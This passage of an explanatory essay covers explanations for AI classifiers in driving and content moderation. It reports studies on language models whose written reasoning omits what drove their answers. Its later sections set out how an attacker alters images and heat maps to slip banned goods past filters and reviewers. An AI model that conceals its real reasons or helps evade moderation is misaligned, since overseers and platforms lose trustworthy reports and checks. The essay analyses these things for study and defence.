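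4. **A ranked queue.** People review what is left, starting with the most urgent posts. A simple ranking multiplies the probability that a post breaks the rules by the severity of the harm and the number of people likely to see it in the next hour. A post with a 50 per cent chance of being a scam and 100,000 expected viewers would come far ahead of a near-certain scam with 20.

Pinterest recorded 99 per cent of its decisions as partially automated and without automated detection, but claimed very high levels of full automation in its own report. Matching may explain the discrepancy, since both descriptions could fit a system in which a person judges one picture and software then removes every copy. The median age of the content when Pinterest acted was 372 days, which would make sense if the software were searching through old posts. Trujillo and colleagues do not offer this explanation,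 and Pinterest may have had other reasons.

Some invented but plausible numbers illustrate how much work the four steps save on the 100 million daily items. Matching removes 500,000. The classifier leaves up 97.5 million, removes 1 million and sends 1 million to the language model. The language model decides 900,000 of those, which leaves 100,000 for people to review. The platform now needs 139 reviewers instead of 139,000.

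Those reviewers see one item in a thousand, and only items that the software classified with low confidence. If the classifier gives a fraudulent offer a low fraud score, the offer stays up and nobody reviews it unless a user complains.

Being in the queue does not guarantee a review either. If 200,000 posts arrive each day and the staff can review 100,000, the lower-ranked half goes unread, and the next day's urgent posts push it further down. A platform may therefore say it "sends posts for human review" even if some of them are never reviewed.

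### When a late review is useless

A person takes 30 seconds to review a post, but the post may wait hours for its turn. How much the wait matters depends on how many people see the post in the meantime. If a post has 100 views and the number doubles every half-hour, it will have more than 100,000 after five hours, and a reviewer who removes it then can only prevent later views. If an old post gets two views a week, reviewing it today rather than on Friday makes almost no difference, and the platform only needs enough staff to reach it eventually.

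Advertisements and product listings can usually wait as well. If a platform holds an advertisement until somebody approves it, the advertiser loses some sales, but the delay exposes nobody to a scam. A human in the loop is therefore practical for advertisements if there are enough reviewers.

Of the content that platforms filter, livestreams are the most like driving. There is no finished video to compare with known material, so the software has to classify the footage as it arrives, and a moderator can check it only while others are already watching. In March 2019 a gunman broadcast his attack on worshippers in Christchurch, New Zealand, live on Facebook. Facebook's software did not stop the broadcast. The company said at the time that the broadcast received fewer than 200 views while it was live, and that the first user report came 12 minutes after it ended, too late for a moderator to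 interrupt it.

Other users then uploaded copies of the recording. Facebook removed about 1.5 million of them in the first 24 hours, including 1.2 million that it blocked at upload. The difficulty at this stage was the number of copies, but people had already judged the video, so software could match most of them without further human review. About 300,000 copies still got past the check at upload. During the live broadcast, more moderators would have helped only if something had alerted them in time.

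### Meta's move to language models in 2026

In March 2026, Meta announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that it would introduce more advanced AI systems over the next few years to take over much of its human reviewers' work, and rely less on outside firms for content enforcement. According to Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026), Meta built these systems on large language models and has paid reviewers from firms such as Accenture.

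Meta said that in early tests the systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams and made over 60 per cent fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught. According to Meta, they worked in languages spoken by 98 per cent of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. Meta promised to deploy each system only once it consistently outperformed existing methods. People would still make the most serious decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts and reports to law enforcement.

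The change was faster than "the next few years" might suggest. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* cites a June report in the Financial Times that language models had already replaced half of all requests for human review, and that Meta wanted them to handle nine in ten for certain content types by the end of 2026. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* gives the target as more than 90 per cent. These figures cover only cases that would otherwise have gone to people, and exclude the much larger number of posts that Meta's older classifiers already handled alone.

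Accounts of the newspaper's report differ on when the first half was replaced. The Decoder dates it to 2025, but ifeng's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) dates it to 2026 and adds that the report relied on four people familiar with the matter. The later date fits better with Meta's March post, which described the systems as still in early tests.

The Financial Times's sources said the change could save Meta billions of dollars a year. Meta denied that cost was the reason and pointed to quality, saying that its language models made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than people and found 10 per cent more violations. Ekonomichna Pravda's *Facebook прискорює заміну людської модерації штучним інтелектом* describes the tests behind these figures as preliminary. In May 2025, Meta had said only that language models were starting to outperform people in selected policy areas, according to WBHM's *Meta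 plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy*.

Both percentages are relative to human performance. If reviewers made 1,000 mistakes on some set of posts, the models would make 870, and if reviewers found 1,000 violations, the models would find 1,100. In its statement, Meta does not say how many posts were in the test, what languages they were in, or how it decided which answers were correct. Readers therefore cannot work out an error rate from the claim or estimate how many harmless posts the models remove each day.

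No outside evaluator has published a check of the figures. Days after the March announcement, the Oversight Board's co-chairs asked Meta to publish its test results and called for independent oversight of the transition. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues welcomed the possible benefits, including fewer wrongful removals and less exposure of reviewers to disturbing material. They also warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language, and wanted Meta to show how its models perform across cultures and conflict zones.

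Some of Meta's employees disputed its account. According to heise online, insiders said in June that the models blocked or hid harmless content, and that Meta was moving too quickly and without adequate measures of performance. Meta rejected the criticism. In November, employees told the Guardian that the systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and took down posts they should have left up. One called the situation "really a mess" (Dupré, 2026, *Meta’s Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*). Some remaining teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff.

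Meta told the Guardian that its "latest tests" showed 13 per cent fewer mistakes and 10 per cent more violations found, the same figures it had given in June. New tests may have produced identical results, or Meta may have repeated the June figures, which would not reflect performance after months of wider use.

The employees could be right even if Meta's average is accurate. Suppose human reviewers made 1,000 mistakes, 900 on posts in major languages and 100 on posts in smaller ones. If the models made 720 and 150, the total would fall by 13 per cent, but mistakes in the smaller languages would rise by half. A breakdown by language would show whether this is happening. The employees' accounts are good evidence that serious mistakes occur, but a few anonymous interviews cannot show how common they are. Some of these employees may also fear for their jobs, and Meta has a financial interest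 in the models' success.

The employees also said that it had become harder for users to get mistakes fixed. One told the Guardian that even users who knew somebody at Meta found it very difficult to reach a person who could help. According to ifeng, people usually handle users' appeals against Meta's decisions. In the EU, platforms of all kinds reversed almost 50 million decisions in two years, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). If Meta cuts its reviewers in proportion to the fall in the number of posts they check before removal, it may have too few left to handle appeals.

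## Deciding what an explanation can still be used for

People can't review most of a self-driving car's decisions in time, and a content filter makes too many decisions for people to review most of them. An operator who adds explanations to such a system has to decide who will read them and what the reader can still do afterwards. Decision theorists have a standard measure of how much reading an explanation helps, called the *value of information*. It is the expected outcome of the best action the reader could choose with the information, minus that of the best action without it.

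For an explanation, only the actions still open once somebody has read it should count. Let *A* be the set of those actions, *Z* the explanation, *S* the true state of the world (for instance, whether a sign really closes a ramp) and *u*(*a*, *S*) the value of the outcome if the person takes action *a*. The explanation is worth

*V* = E[ maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *S*) | *Z*] ] − maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *S*)],

where E stands for an average weighted by probability and *a* ranges over *A*. In the first term, the person picks the best action for each explanation they might see. In the second, they pick one action without seeing any. If *A* contains only one action, neither term involves a choice. The average outcome of that action over all possible explanations is simply its average outcome, so the two terms are equal and *V* is zero, however accurate the explanation.

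*When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples*, the preprint of a survey by Vadillo, Santana and Lozano (2021), presents the argument in words, without this formula. The calculation reconstructs their reasoning and shows what their claim depends on.

Suppose a car's classifier labels a sign as a speed limit, but there is a one in ten chance that the sign actually says the ramp is closed. The driver can carry on or pull over. Carrying on leads to a loss of 100 if the ramp is closed and no loss if the sign is a speed limit. Pulling over leads to a loss of 5 in either case. Without an explanation, the average loss from carrying on is 10, so the driver should pull over.

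Now suppose the car also shows a heat map. The highlighting falls outside the sign in 80 per cent of misreadings, but also in 20 per cent of correct readings. The driver will therefore see highlighting outside the sign 26 per cent of the time. When that happens, the chance of a misreading is 31 per cent and pulling over is best. When the highlighting falls on the sign, the chance of a misreading is 2.7 per cent and carrying on is best. The average loss is 0.26 × 5 + 0.74 × 2.7, or about 3.3.

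| Actions still open | Explanation | Average cost without it | Average cost with it | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on or pull over | Heat map | 5 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| Carry on or pull over | Perfect | 5 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Carry on only | Heat map | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Carry on only | Perfect | 10 | 10 | 0 |

An explanation can also be useless to someone with plenty of time. If the odd highlighting appeared in 50 per cent of misreadings and 40 per cent of correct readings, the driver should pull over with or without it, so the map would not help the driver decide.

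Waiting for an explanation can even do harm. If the car passes the last safe place to stop while the driver studies the heat map, the driver faces a loss of 10 instead of 5. The formula omits this increase because it compares only the actions that remain after reading. An engineer designing a driver's display should therefore also compare reading the explanation with acting at once.

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, similarly define the value of an explanation as the improvement it allows in a specified decision. They also prove that an ideal reasoner who already has the input and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation, because the explanation method computes its output from those two things and so adds no information. The driver in the example benefits from the heat map only because people cannot work out everything that the picture and the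 label imply.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) points out that real people may also do worse than the calculation allows, since they can misread a signal or give it too much or too little weight. Guo and colleagues therefore measure a *behavioural value* separately, by comparing people's average results with and without the explanation. This value can be negative, meaning that people did worse with the explanation. Their framework keeps the available actions fixed, whereas a driver loses options as the car moves.

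In filtering, a person who reads an explanation can usually still act on it. A moderator can restore a removed post or take down one that the filter missed. The value of explaining a post to the moderator reviewing it doesn't depend on how many other posts go unread. If a platform produces *m* explanations at a cost of *c* each, and people read *n* of them, each with a value of *V*, the net value is *nV* − *mc*. The platform can avoid most of the cost by explaining only the posts that reach a person.

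### What it costs to produce an explanation

Grad-CAM, the heat-map method described earlier, takes little computation because it needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. The backward pass computes *gradients*, the rates at which the score would change if each internal value changed slightly. Other popular methods do not use the network's internal values, so they have to run the network many times and compare the results.

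LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) divides an image into patches and makes many copies of it with random patches hidden. It runs the classifier on each copy and fits a simple formula to the scores, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. In this formula, each visible patch adds or subtracts a fixed amount, which is the patch's importance. With 1,000 copies, a common setting, the classifier has to run 1,000 times to explain one prediction.

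SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) takes its rule from game theory, where the Shapley value divides a payoff among players according to what each contributes. Here the players are the *M* patches, and *v*(*T*) is the classifier's score when only the patches in the set *T* are visible. The importance of patch *i* is

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*T*|! (*M* − |*T*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*T* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*T*) ],

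with the sum running over every set *T* of the other patches. In words, it is the average change in the score when patch *i* appears, over all the orders in which one could reveal the patches. An exact answer requires 2ᴹ runs, which is more than a million for 20 patches. KernelSHAP, a widely used version, estimates the answer from a sample of sets.

Integrated gradients adds up gradients at several points on the way from a blank image to the real one, so it takes longer the more points it uses. In *DeepCSHAP* (2024), integrated gradients with five points took about five times as long as a single gradient.

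The table below shows how long these methods took on image classifiers. *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation* (2020) reports the times for Grad-CAM, integrated gradients and RISE, which also hides random parts of the image. The LIME time comes from *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), which used satellite and aerial images, and the KernelSHAP and FastSHAP times come from *FastSHAP* (2021).

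| Method | What it runs | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | A second network, once | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | One forward and one backward pass | 0.006–0.019 |
| Integrated gradients | One forward and one backward pass per point | 0.5–0.7 |
| RISE | The classifier, thousands of times | 26–64 |
| LIME | The classifier, hundreds or thousands of times | 29 |
| KernelSHAP | The classifier, thousands of times | 27–65 |

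The timings came from different hardware and images, so only the large gaps between them are meaningful. Even the order of the methods by speed can change with the data. In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024), an analysis of explanation methods in business research, LIME took about 0.1 seconds per case and SHAP took 30 to 90 seconds.

If a car's software classified a new camera frame every 100 milliseconds, Grad-CAM would fit into that cycle, provided the car's computer had spare capacity. LIME would be too slow, since at 65 miles an hour the car would travel more than 800 metres before LIME had explained one frame. Using fewer altered copies of the frame would make LIME faster but less reliable, and it is already unstable. In *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images* (2024), five runs of LIME on the same image gave substantially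 different explanations.

Researchers have found ways to compute explanations much faster. FastSHAP trains a second network to predict the SHAP values directly. On one image collection, training took almost two and a half hours, about as long as KernelSHAP needed to explain 135 images. *Real-Time Incremental Explanations for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Calderón-Peña, Chockler and Kelly, 2024) presents a method that transforms existing heat maps instead of computing new ones from scratch for every frame. The paper reports explanations similar in quality to the best existing ones, produced about 100 times faster, and describes them as usable in real time.

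Computing a heat map faster gives a driver little extra time to use it. A driver needs a few seconds to take over even without a heat map to interpret. Producing the map in two milliseconds instead of 20 saves 18 milliseconds, in which a car at 65 miles an hour travels half a metre.

For a content filter, total computing time matters more than the delay for each image. Explaining 100 million images a day with LIME, at 29 seconds each, would keep about 33,000 computers running around the clock. Explaining only the 100,000 that reached reviewers in the earlier example would take 33. With Grad-CAM, a platform could explain all 100 million on about 22 computers, but nobody would read 99.9 per cent of the explanations.

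### Whether explanations help people who have time

There is only weak evidence that explanations help people catch a classifier's mistakes. Explanations should be most useful to moderators, who have time to read them before deciding.

In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), Bansal, Wu and colleagues paid crowd workers to judge whether 50 beer reviews were positive or negative, with about 100 people in each group. The AI was right about 84 per cent of the reviews, and people working alone were right about 82 per cent. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence reached 89 per cent. Another group also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the answer, and reached 88 per cent, not a significant difference. Adding explanations brought no significant gain on book reviews or law-school admission questions either. Even highlights chosen by an expert did no better than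 the software's on the beer and book reviews.

On the beer reviews and the law questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, a difference the average does not show. The explanations apparently made people more willing to agree with the AI, which is a serious drawback for a reviewer whose job is to catch the software's errors. The participants took about 17 seconds per review, not far from the 30 seconds assumed earlier for a moderator.

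Fok and Weld (2023) argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that such results occur because an explanation helps with a decision only if it lets the person check the answer more easily than they could have worked it out themselves. Their example is a maze. If an AI draws a route through it, anyone can follow the line and see whether it crosses a wall. By contrast, highlighted words in a review show what influenced the AI, but a person still has to read the whole review to find out whether the AI was right.

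Fok and Weld tabulate 29 tasks from published experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed checking in five tasks, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. In 21 tasks, including fraud detection and the detection of toxic comments with influential words highlighted, the explanations did not allow checking and the combination had no such advantage. In the other three tasks the combination did better, but people did just as well with only the AI's answer and confidence. Fok and Weld already knew the results when they decided which explanations allowed checking, so the pattern is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance.

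Moderators may benefit most from explanations that contain evidence. When software removes a picture because it matches a known terrorist image, it can show both pictures side by side. When it flags a post as a scam, it can quote the sentence that asks for payment in gift cards. A heat map over a sarcastic post would help much less, because the moderator would still have to decide whether the post is a joke.

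Guo and colleagues dispute the theory, arguing that people may still learn from an explanation that reveals nothing about the right answer. They may learn that the model is unreliable on this kind of case, and so rely on their own knowledge. This seems correct in principle, so ease of checking is not strictly necessary. However, the heat maps in these experiments rarely had that effect.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Genuine LIME highlights raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, but highlights on random words raised it by 7, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped. Random highlights contain no information about the review, so at least part of the benefit must have come from something else, perhaps a greater willingness to follow an AI that was better at the task than the participants were.

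Larger reviews have found mixed results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. The follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), uses AI agents to find and analyse new experiments, and covers 420 papers on generative AI. It found that, compared with working alone, people gained more from working with AI when the AI gave an explanation.

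The newer result does not show that explanations help people catch errors. If an AI is better than the people it advises, anything that persuades them to agree with it will raise their scores, even if they accept all its mistakes. In the experiments in the 2026 analysis that also tested the AI alone, people working with AI did worse on average than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better. The analysis describes its finding on explanations as exploratory, because experiments with explanations may have differed from the rest in other ways. It also excludes experiments with simple classifiers, so the result may not apply to a conventional content filter.

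In one set of experiments in the 2024 analysis, an AI detected fake hotel reviews with 73 per cent accuracy, people alone managed 55 per cent, and people advised by the AI reached 69 per cent, which was worse than the AI alone. On pictures of birds, where people were better than the AI, the combination beat both. A platform whose classifier is more accurate than its moderators could therefore lose accuracy by letting them overrule any of its decisions. However, platforms mostly send moderators the cases the classifier is unsure about, and people may well be better at those even if they are worse on average.

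### What changes under time pressure

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked 316 people to choose medicines for imaginary aliens by applying a list of rules to their symptoms. An AI recommended a medicine and gave a short reason. Its recommendation was the best one 60 per cent of the time, acceptable but inferior 20 per cent, and wrong the remaining 20 per cent. Half the participants had an on-screen clock with a recommended limit of one minute per alien.

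The researchers counted how often people gave the same answer as the AI when its advice was wrong or inferior. When the advice appeared at the start, this happened 41 per cent of the time without time pressure and 59 per cent with it. When people had to give their own answer before seeing the advice, the figures were 36 and 44 per cent. Under time pressure, answering first took 55 seconds per alien, compared with 41 seconds when the advice appeared at the start.

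Hurried people still did better with the AI, scoring 0.74 on average when they saw its advice at the start and 0.51 when they had no help. Time pressure made them worse at catching bad advice, but most of the advice was good. The recommendation and the reason always appeared together, so we can't tell from the experiment how much each contributed. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 159 people worked both with and without time pressure, and they did not accept significantly more bad advice under pressure. The team noticed that people who had worked under time pressure kept working quickly after it was removed.

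Moderators usually have less than a minute to judge a post, and drivers have far less than that to react. Moderators under a quota may therefore behave more like the hurried participants than the relaxed ones. A platform could ask them to judge each post before seeing the classifier's output, but if this slowed them as much as it slowed the participants, the platform would need about a third more staff. A moderator who spends 30 seconds on each post can review 720 posts in six hours, but only 617 if reading an explanation adds five seconds to each.

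Adding a human reviewer therefore does not make useless explanations reliable. Unlike a robotaxi passenger, a reviewer has a choice, but an explanation may leave that choice unchanged or make it worse.

### Explanations for engineers and investigators

Before releasing the classifier, engineers can collect more training images, retrain it, restrict where the car may drive or delay the release. They also look at many cases together, so one misleading explanation matters less to them than to a driver.

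Suppose a classifier has missed the closure sign in 500 test images. Grad-CAM can produce heat maps for all of them in about ten seconds, and LIME in about four hours. If most of the maps highlight the traffic cones instead of the sign, the engineers might suspect that the network has learned to recognise closures by their cones. They can test this by photographing closure signs with and without cones. The heat maps don't prove anything, but they help the engineers choose an experiment. Fok and Weld give the medical example of software that diagnoses lung cancer by highlighting a mark outside the lung, which shows that something is wrong with the software. They suggest that explanations may be better suited to debugging and auditing than to individual decisions.

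An explanation can help engineers find faults in a model only if it reflects how the model works, and some do not. *Vision-Language Cross-Attention for Real-Time Autonomous Driving* (2025) summarises tests in which many heat maps stayed the same after researchers scrambled the network's weights. A heat map that does not change when the weights do cannot reveal a fault in them. In the best-known of these tests, by Adebayo and colleagues in 2018, results differed greatly between methods, and Grad-CAM passed. But *Vision-Language Cross-Attention* also cites work on driving in which Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted road edges that the driving software had not used. Engineers can run the scrambling test on their own classifier before they trust its heat maps.

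Guo and colleagues tried to measure how much explanations help with an audit. They trained two language models on online comments, one with toxic comments included and one without. Another language model, standing in for a human auditor, then had to identify which was which from explanations. The explanations came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into features, many of which correspond to recognisable ideas. Showing the auditor the five most important features raised its accuracy by only 4 percentage points, although the features contained enough information for a much larger gain. Human experts might have done better or worse.

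Investigators also have time to examine explanations after a failure. They can no longer prevent that collision or wrongful removal, but they can recommend a recall, a new threshold or a change to the training data. If the operator has saved the input and the exact software version, investigators can compute any explanation they like weeks later, so a car needs to keep good records but doesn't have to produce explanations while it drives.

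Those records have to cover more than the classifier. A heat map might help explain a recognition failure but not a planning fault, and Waymo's construction-zone recall involved both. An investigator would first have to see what category the software had assigned and what the planner did with it. LIME is also unstable, so two investigators could get different explanations of the same frame. They can reduce this problem by using many more altered copies of the frame, since they have time to wait for the result.

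### Explanations that other software reads

A program can read an explanation in milliseconds, so it can use one while the car or filter is running, for instance to detect adversarial examples. An attacker who slightly changes many pixels in an image of a road sign may get the label they want but leave an unusual pattern of importance scores, such as small contributions from all over the image instead of large ones from the sign. A developer can train a second classifier to distinguish the scores of normal inputs from those of altered ones.

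Watson and colleagues used SHAP values to detect adversarial examples in health records and chest X-rays, according to the literature review in Devabhakthini, Parida and colleagues' *Analyzing the Impact of Adversarial Examples on Explainable Machine Learning* (2023). Watson's team compared its detector with ML-LOO, an earlier method that hides one feature at a time and measures how widely the resulting scores vary. This is evidence that the idea can work, but not that it works on the road, where, unlike health records and X-rays, inputs can arrive ten times a second.

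KernelSHAP is far too slow for a moving car, but Grad-CAM and FastSHAP might be fast enough. False alarms are a harder problem than speed. At ten frames a second, a camera produces 36,000 frames an hour, so a detector that wrongly flagged one per cent of them would raise 360 false alarms an hour. The car could not brake hard at each one, but it might wait for several suspicious frames in a row or compare the sign with its map.

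The proof by Guo and colleagues implies that an ideal detector could get all the information such a detector uses from the input and the prediction alone. In practice, importance scores may still help by making the traces of an attack easier to learn. These detectors therefore give explanations a use in deployments without human review. An attacker who knows about the detector has to control the explanation as well as the label, even though no person sees either.

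### Moderation models that write out their reasons

Some moderation systems produce a written reason as part of classifying a post. OpenAI released one, gpt-oss-safeguard, in October 2025 in two sizes that anyone can download and run. Like the policy-reading models described earlier, it receives a written policy with each post. It writes out its reasoning step by step before classifying the post.

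The reasoning takes time because the model generates it one word fragment, or *token*, at a time. If it generates 300 tokens per post at 100 tokens a second, each post takes three seconds, compared with perhaps 20 milliseconds for an ordinary classifier. If each copy of the model handled one post at a time, the one million doubtful posts a day in the earlier filtering example would require about 35 copies running around the clock, and all 100 million posts would require about 3,500.

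OpenAI acknowledged the model could be too slow and costly to run on all of a platform's content. It said it used smaller, faster classifiers to choose what its own internal version should examine, and ran some checks after the content had appeared. It also said a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples could be more accurate than the model. A platform would therefore choose such a model mainly for its flexibility and written reasons.

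The reasons a language model gives for a decision may not be the real ones. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models sample questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models became more likely to choose A on new questions, but their written reasoning hardly ever mentioned the pattern and instead gave other grounds for choosing A. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints to questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both experiments used multiple-choice questions and models that developers have since replaced, so the percentages may not apply to a current moderation model.

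*Vision-Language Cross-Attention* proposes that driving software should produce its action and a verbal reason in the same pass through the network, and claims that this eliminates mismatches between them. Producing both at once prevents the reason from describing an older version of the software, but it doesn't guarantee that the stated reason caused the action, because the network could compute the two from different features of the scene. Reasoning written before the answer is more likely to influence it, since the model generates the answer partly from the text it has already written, though that reasoning may still omit other influences on the answer.

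An operator can test the reasons a moderation model gives by editing the policy. If the model flags a post under the rule against selling prescription drugs, the operator deletes that rule and runs the post again. If the model now allows the post, the rule probably mattered. If it still flags the post and cites a different rule, the post may break both rules, or the model may have flagged it for another reason, such as the author's dialect, and cited a rule that fit. Replacing the dialect with standard spelling and running the post a third time would help distinguish these possibilities.

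How much an explanation's faithfulness to the model matters depends on who reads it. Fok and Weld argue that for a single decision, a reason people can check is more useful than one that faithfully describes the model's workings. A moderator who reads that a post offers prescription drugs for sale can look for the offer, and if it is there, the removal is justified even if the model was reacting to something else. An engineer who wants to know why the filter removes so many harmless posts from one community needs the real cause, because rewriting the drugs rule will not help if the model is reacting to dialect.

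## Defining what an attacker wants, with and without a human reviewer

Suppose a seller wants to offer an ivory figure on an online marketplace that bans ivory. A classifier checks the photograph, and its label alone determines whether the listing appears. The seller only has to alter the photograph until the classifier labels it as something permitted. If a moderator also looks at the listing, the seller has to mislead both the classifier and the moderator, who may know a great deal about ivory or nothing at all.

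Vadillo and colleagues cover classifiers with and without a human reviewer in one framework. They compare the model's output with what a person would conclude from the same input, and use this comparison to work out which attacks are realistic in each setting.

### Labels, judgements and explanations

The framework uses three categories for an input *x*: the model's label *f*(*x*), the category *h*(*x*) a person would choose, and the true category *y*ₓ. The model misclassifies an ordinary adversarial example *x′* but a person does not, so *f*(*x′*) ≠ *h*(*x′*) = *y*ₓ. A person who sees the wrong label may be able to correct it. In an example from Vadillo and colleagues, an altered traffic sign causes serious harm only if the driver fails to take over quickly enough.

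If a doctor has misread a scan that the model would classify correctly, an attacker can alter the scan so that the model repeats the doctor's mistake, and the doctor then has no reason to reconsider. Vadillo and colleagues call this *human error confirmation*.

To include explanations, let *A*(*x*) be the model's explanation and *B*(*x*) the reasons a person would give. The notation *A* ≈ *B* means that they agree, and *A* ~ *y* means that the explanation supports category *y*. An explanation can support the right category without matching the person's reasons. For example, a heat map highlighting a smooth, pale surface supports "ivory". An expert would instead look for the fine crossing lines that elephant ivory shows in cross-section, where bone has small dark pits.

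The table applies the framework to a photograph of an ivory figure with a strip of bone inlay, standing on a wooden base.

| Type | Condition | Meaning | What a moderator might see |
|---|---|---|---|
| A.0.2 (ordinary attack) | *f* ≠ *h* = *y*ₓ | The label is wrong and the person is right | "Bone", with no explanation |
| A.0.4 (human error confirmation) | *f* = *h* ≠ *y*ₓ | The label repeats the person's mistake | "Bone", when the moderator already thought so |
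| A.1 | *f* = *y*ₓ, *A* ≉ *B* | The label is right but the explanation is wrong | "Ivory", highlighting the background |
| A.1.1 | A.1 and *A* ~ *y*ₓ | The explanation fits the category but misses the real reason | "Ivory", highlighting a smooth area instead of the crossing lines |
| A.2 | *f* ≠ *y*ₓ, *A* ≉ *B* | Label and explanation are both wrong | "Bone", highlighting the background |
| A.2.1 | A.2 and *A* ~ *f* | The explanation supports the wrong label | "Bone", highlighting the inlay |
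| A.2.2 | A.2, *A* ≁ *f* and *A* ≁ *y*ₓ | The explanation supports some other category | "Bone", highlighting the wooden base |
| A.3 | *f* ≠ *y*ₓ, *A* ≈ *B*, *A* ~ *y*ₓ | The label is wrong but the explanation still fits the truth | "Bone", highlighting the crossing lines |

Vadillo and colleagues regard A.2.1 as the most direct extension of an ordinary adversarial example, because the explanation also supports the wrong label. A.2.2 is harder to get past a reviewer, since the picture, the label and the explanation all conflict with one another. In A.3 the label doesn't match the explanation, but an attacker can avoid this mismatch by choosing an explanation that fits both categories. For example, a smooth, pale area could be ivory or bone.

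An attacker can have reasons to change a model's explanation while leaving its label correct, as in A.1. Vadillo and colleagues give the example of a bank's model that rightly rejects a loan application because the applicant's salary is too low. If the explanation gives the applicant's young age as the reason instead, the applicant will not know what to change. An attacker could also discredit a fair model by adding the applicant's religion to its explanation, or conceal a model's bias by replacing the real reasons with acceptable ones.

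The form of the explanation affects what the attacker has to do. With a heat map, the reviewer has to guess how the model used the highlighted parts, and an attacker can exploit that guess. If the explanation is a prototype, the attacker needs similar examples from the wrong category. If it is a counterfactual, the attacker can make the model suggest a change that would not help.

### The eight scenarios

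Whether an attack can work also depends on who reads the output and why. The table follows the numbering in the 2025 journal version. In the 2021 preprint by Vadillo and colleagues, S6 is the expert and S7 is the person with partial expertise.

| Scenario | Situation | Examples | Attacks that could work |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Nobody can correct the output or control its consequences in time | Self-driving cars, mass content filtering | Any that changes the label |
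| S2 | Developers debug or validate the model | Any task | A.1.1, A.2, A.3 |
| S3 | The model's decision outweighs the expert's | Credit risk, risk of reoffending | A.1.1, A.2, A.3 |
| S4 | The reader has no expertise | Bank decisions with secret criteria, malware detection | Any |
| S5 | The reader has medium expertise and expects the model to clarify the case | Difficult diagnoses, economic forecasts | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3 |
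| S6 | The reader is an expert in some respects only | Recognising a dog but not its breed | A.1.1, A.2.1, A.3, if consistent with what the reader knows |
| S7 | The reader is an expert | Ambiguous text, photographs of several objects | A.1.1 and A.3, through ambiguity |
| S8 | The explanation matters more than the label | Predicting machine failures, diagnosis, loans | A.1, A.2.1 |

A task can belong to several scenarios. Vadillo and colleagues list medical diagnosis under both S5 and S8. They also advise giving models in S4 the most protection against attack, because an inexperienced reader will not become suspicious. By the same reasoning, S1 needs at least as much protection, since nobody reads the output before it takes effect.

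### One photograph in three deployments

In S1, the seller of the ivory figure has to find an altered photograph *x′* such that

*f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*ₓ and ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ *ε*.

If the filter computes a single score for ivory, the first condition becomes *s*(*x′*) < *t*. The attacker succeeds with any label other than "ivory", whatever the heat map highlights.

Now suppose that a moderator with no knowledge of ivory checks every listing. The moderator cannot tell ivory from bone, but might become suspicious if the software says "bone" and highlights the tablecloth. The seller therefore has a reason to add a condition:

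*f*(*x′*) = *y*, *A*(*x′*) ~ *y* and ‖*x* − *x′*‖ ≤ *ε*,

where *y* is "bone". Highlighting almost any part of the figure would probably be enough. Vadillo and colleagues go further and say that any type of attack works on a reader with no expertise.

This may underestimate novices. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) exposed ordinary people to simulated attacks on a home-heating app called Squid, which showed them how its simple model worked. All participants said that one of the three kinds of attack was the easiest to detect and another significantly harder. They also reset their profiles much more often after training that recommended resets as a remedy. The resets do not prove that people recognised the attacks correctly, and users of a heating app have more time than moderators. Still, people without expertise seem able to notice some attacks, particularly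 if somebody has told them what to look for.

An expert moderator would look for the crossing lines. If the photograph shows them clearly, highlighting the figure will not persuade the expert that it is bone. The seller needs an explanation that is reasonable for both categories:

*A*(*x′*) ~ *y* and *A*(*x′*) ~ *y*ₓ.

The seller could photograph the figure from an angle that hides the lines, so that highlighting a smooth area fits both materials. The seller could also make the inlay prominent and direct the heat map there. The explanation would then be partly true, because the inlay is bone. In both cases, the choice of photograph matters more than the change to its pixels.

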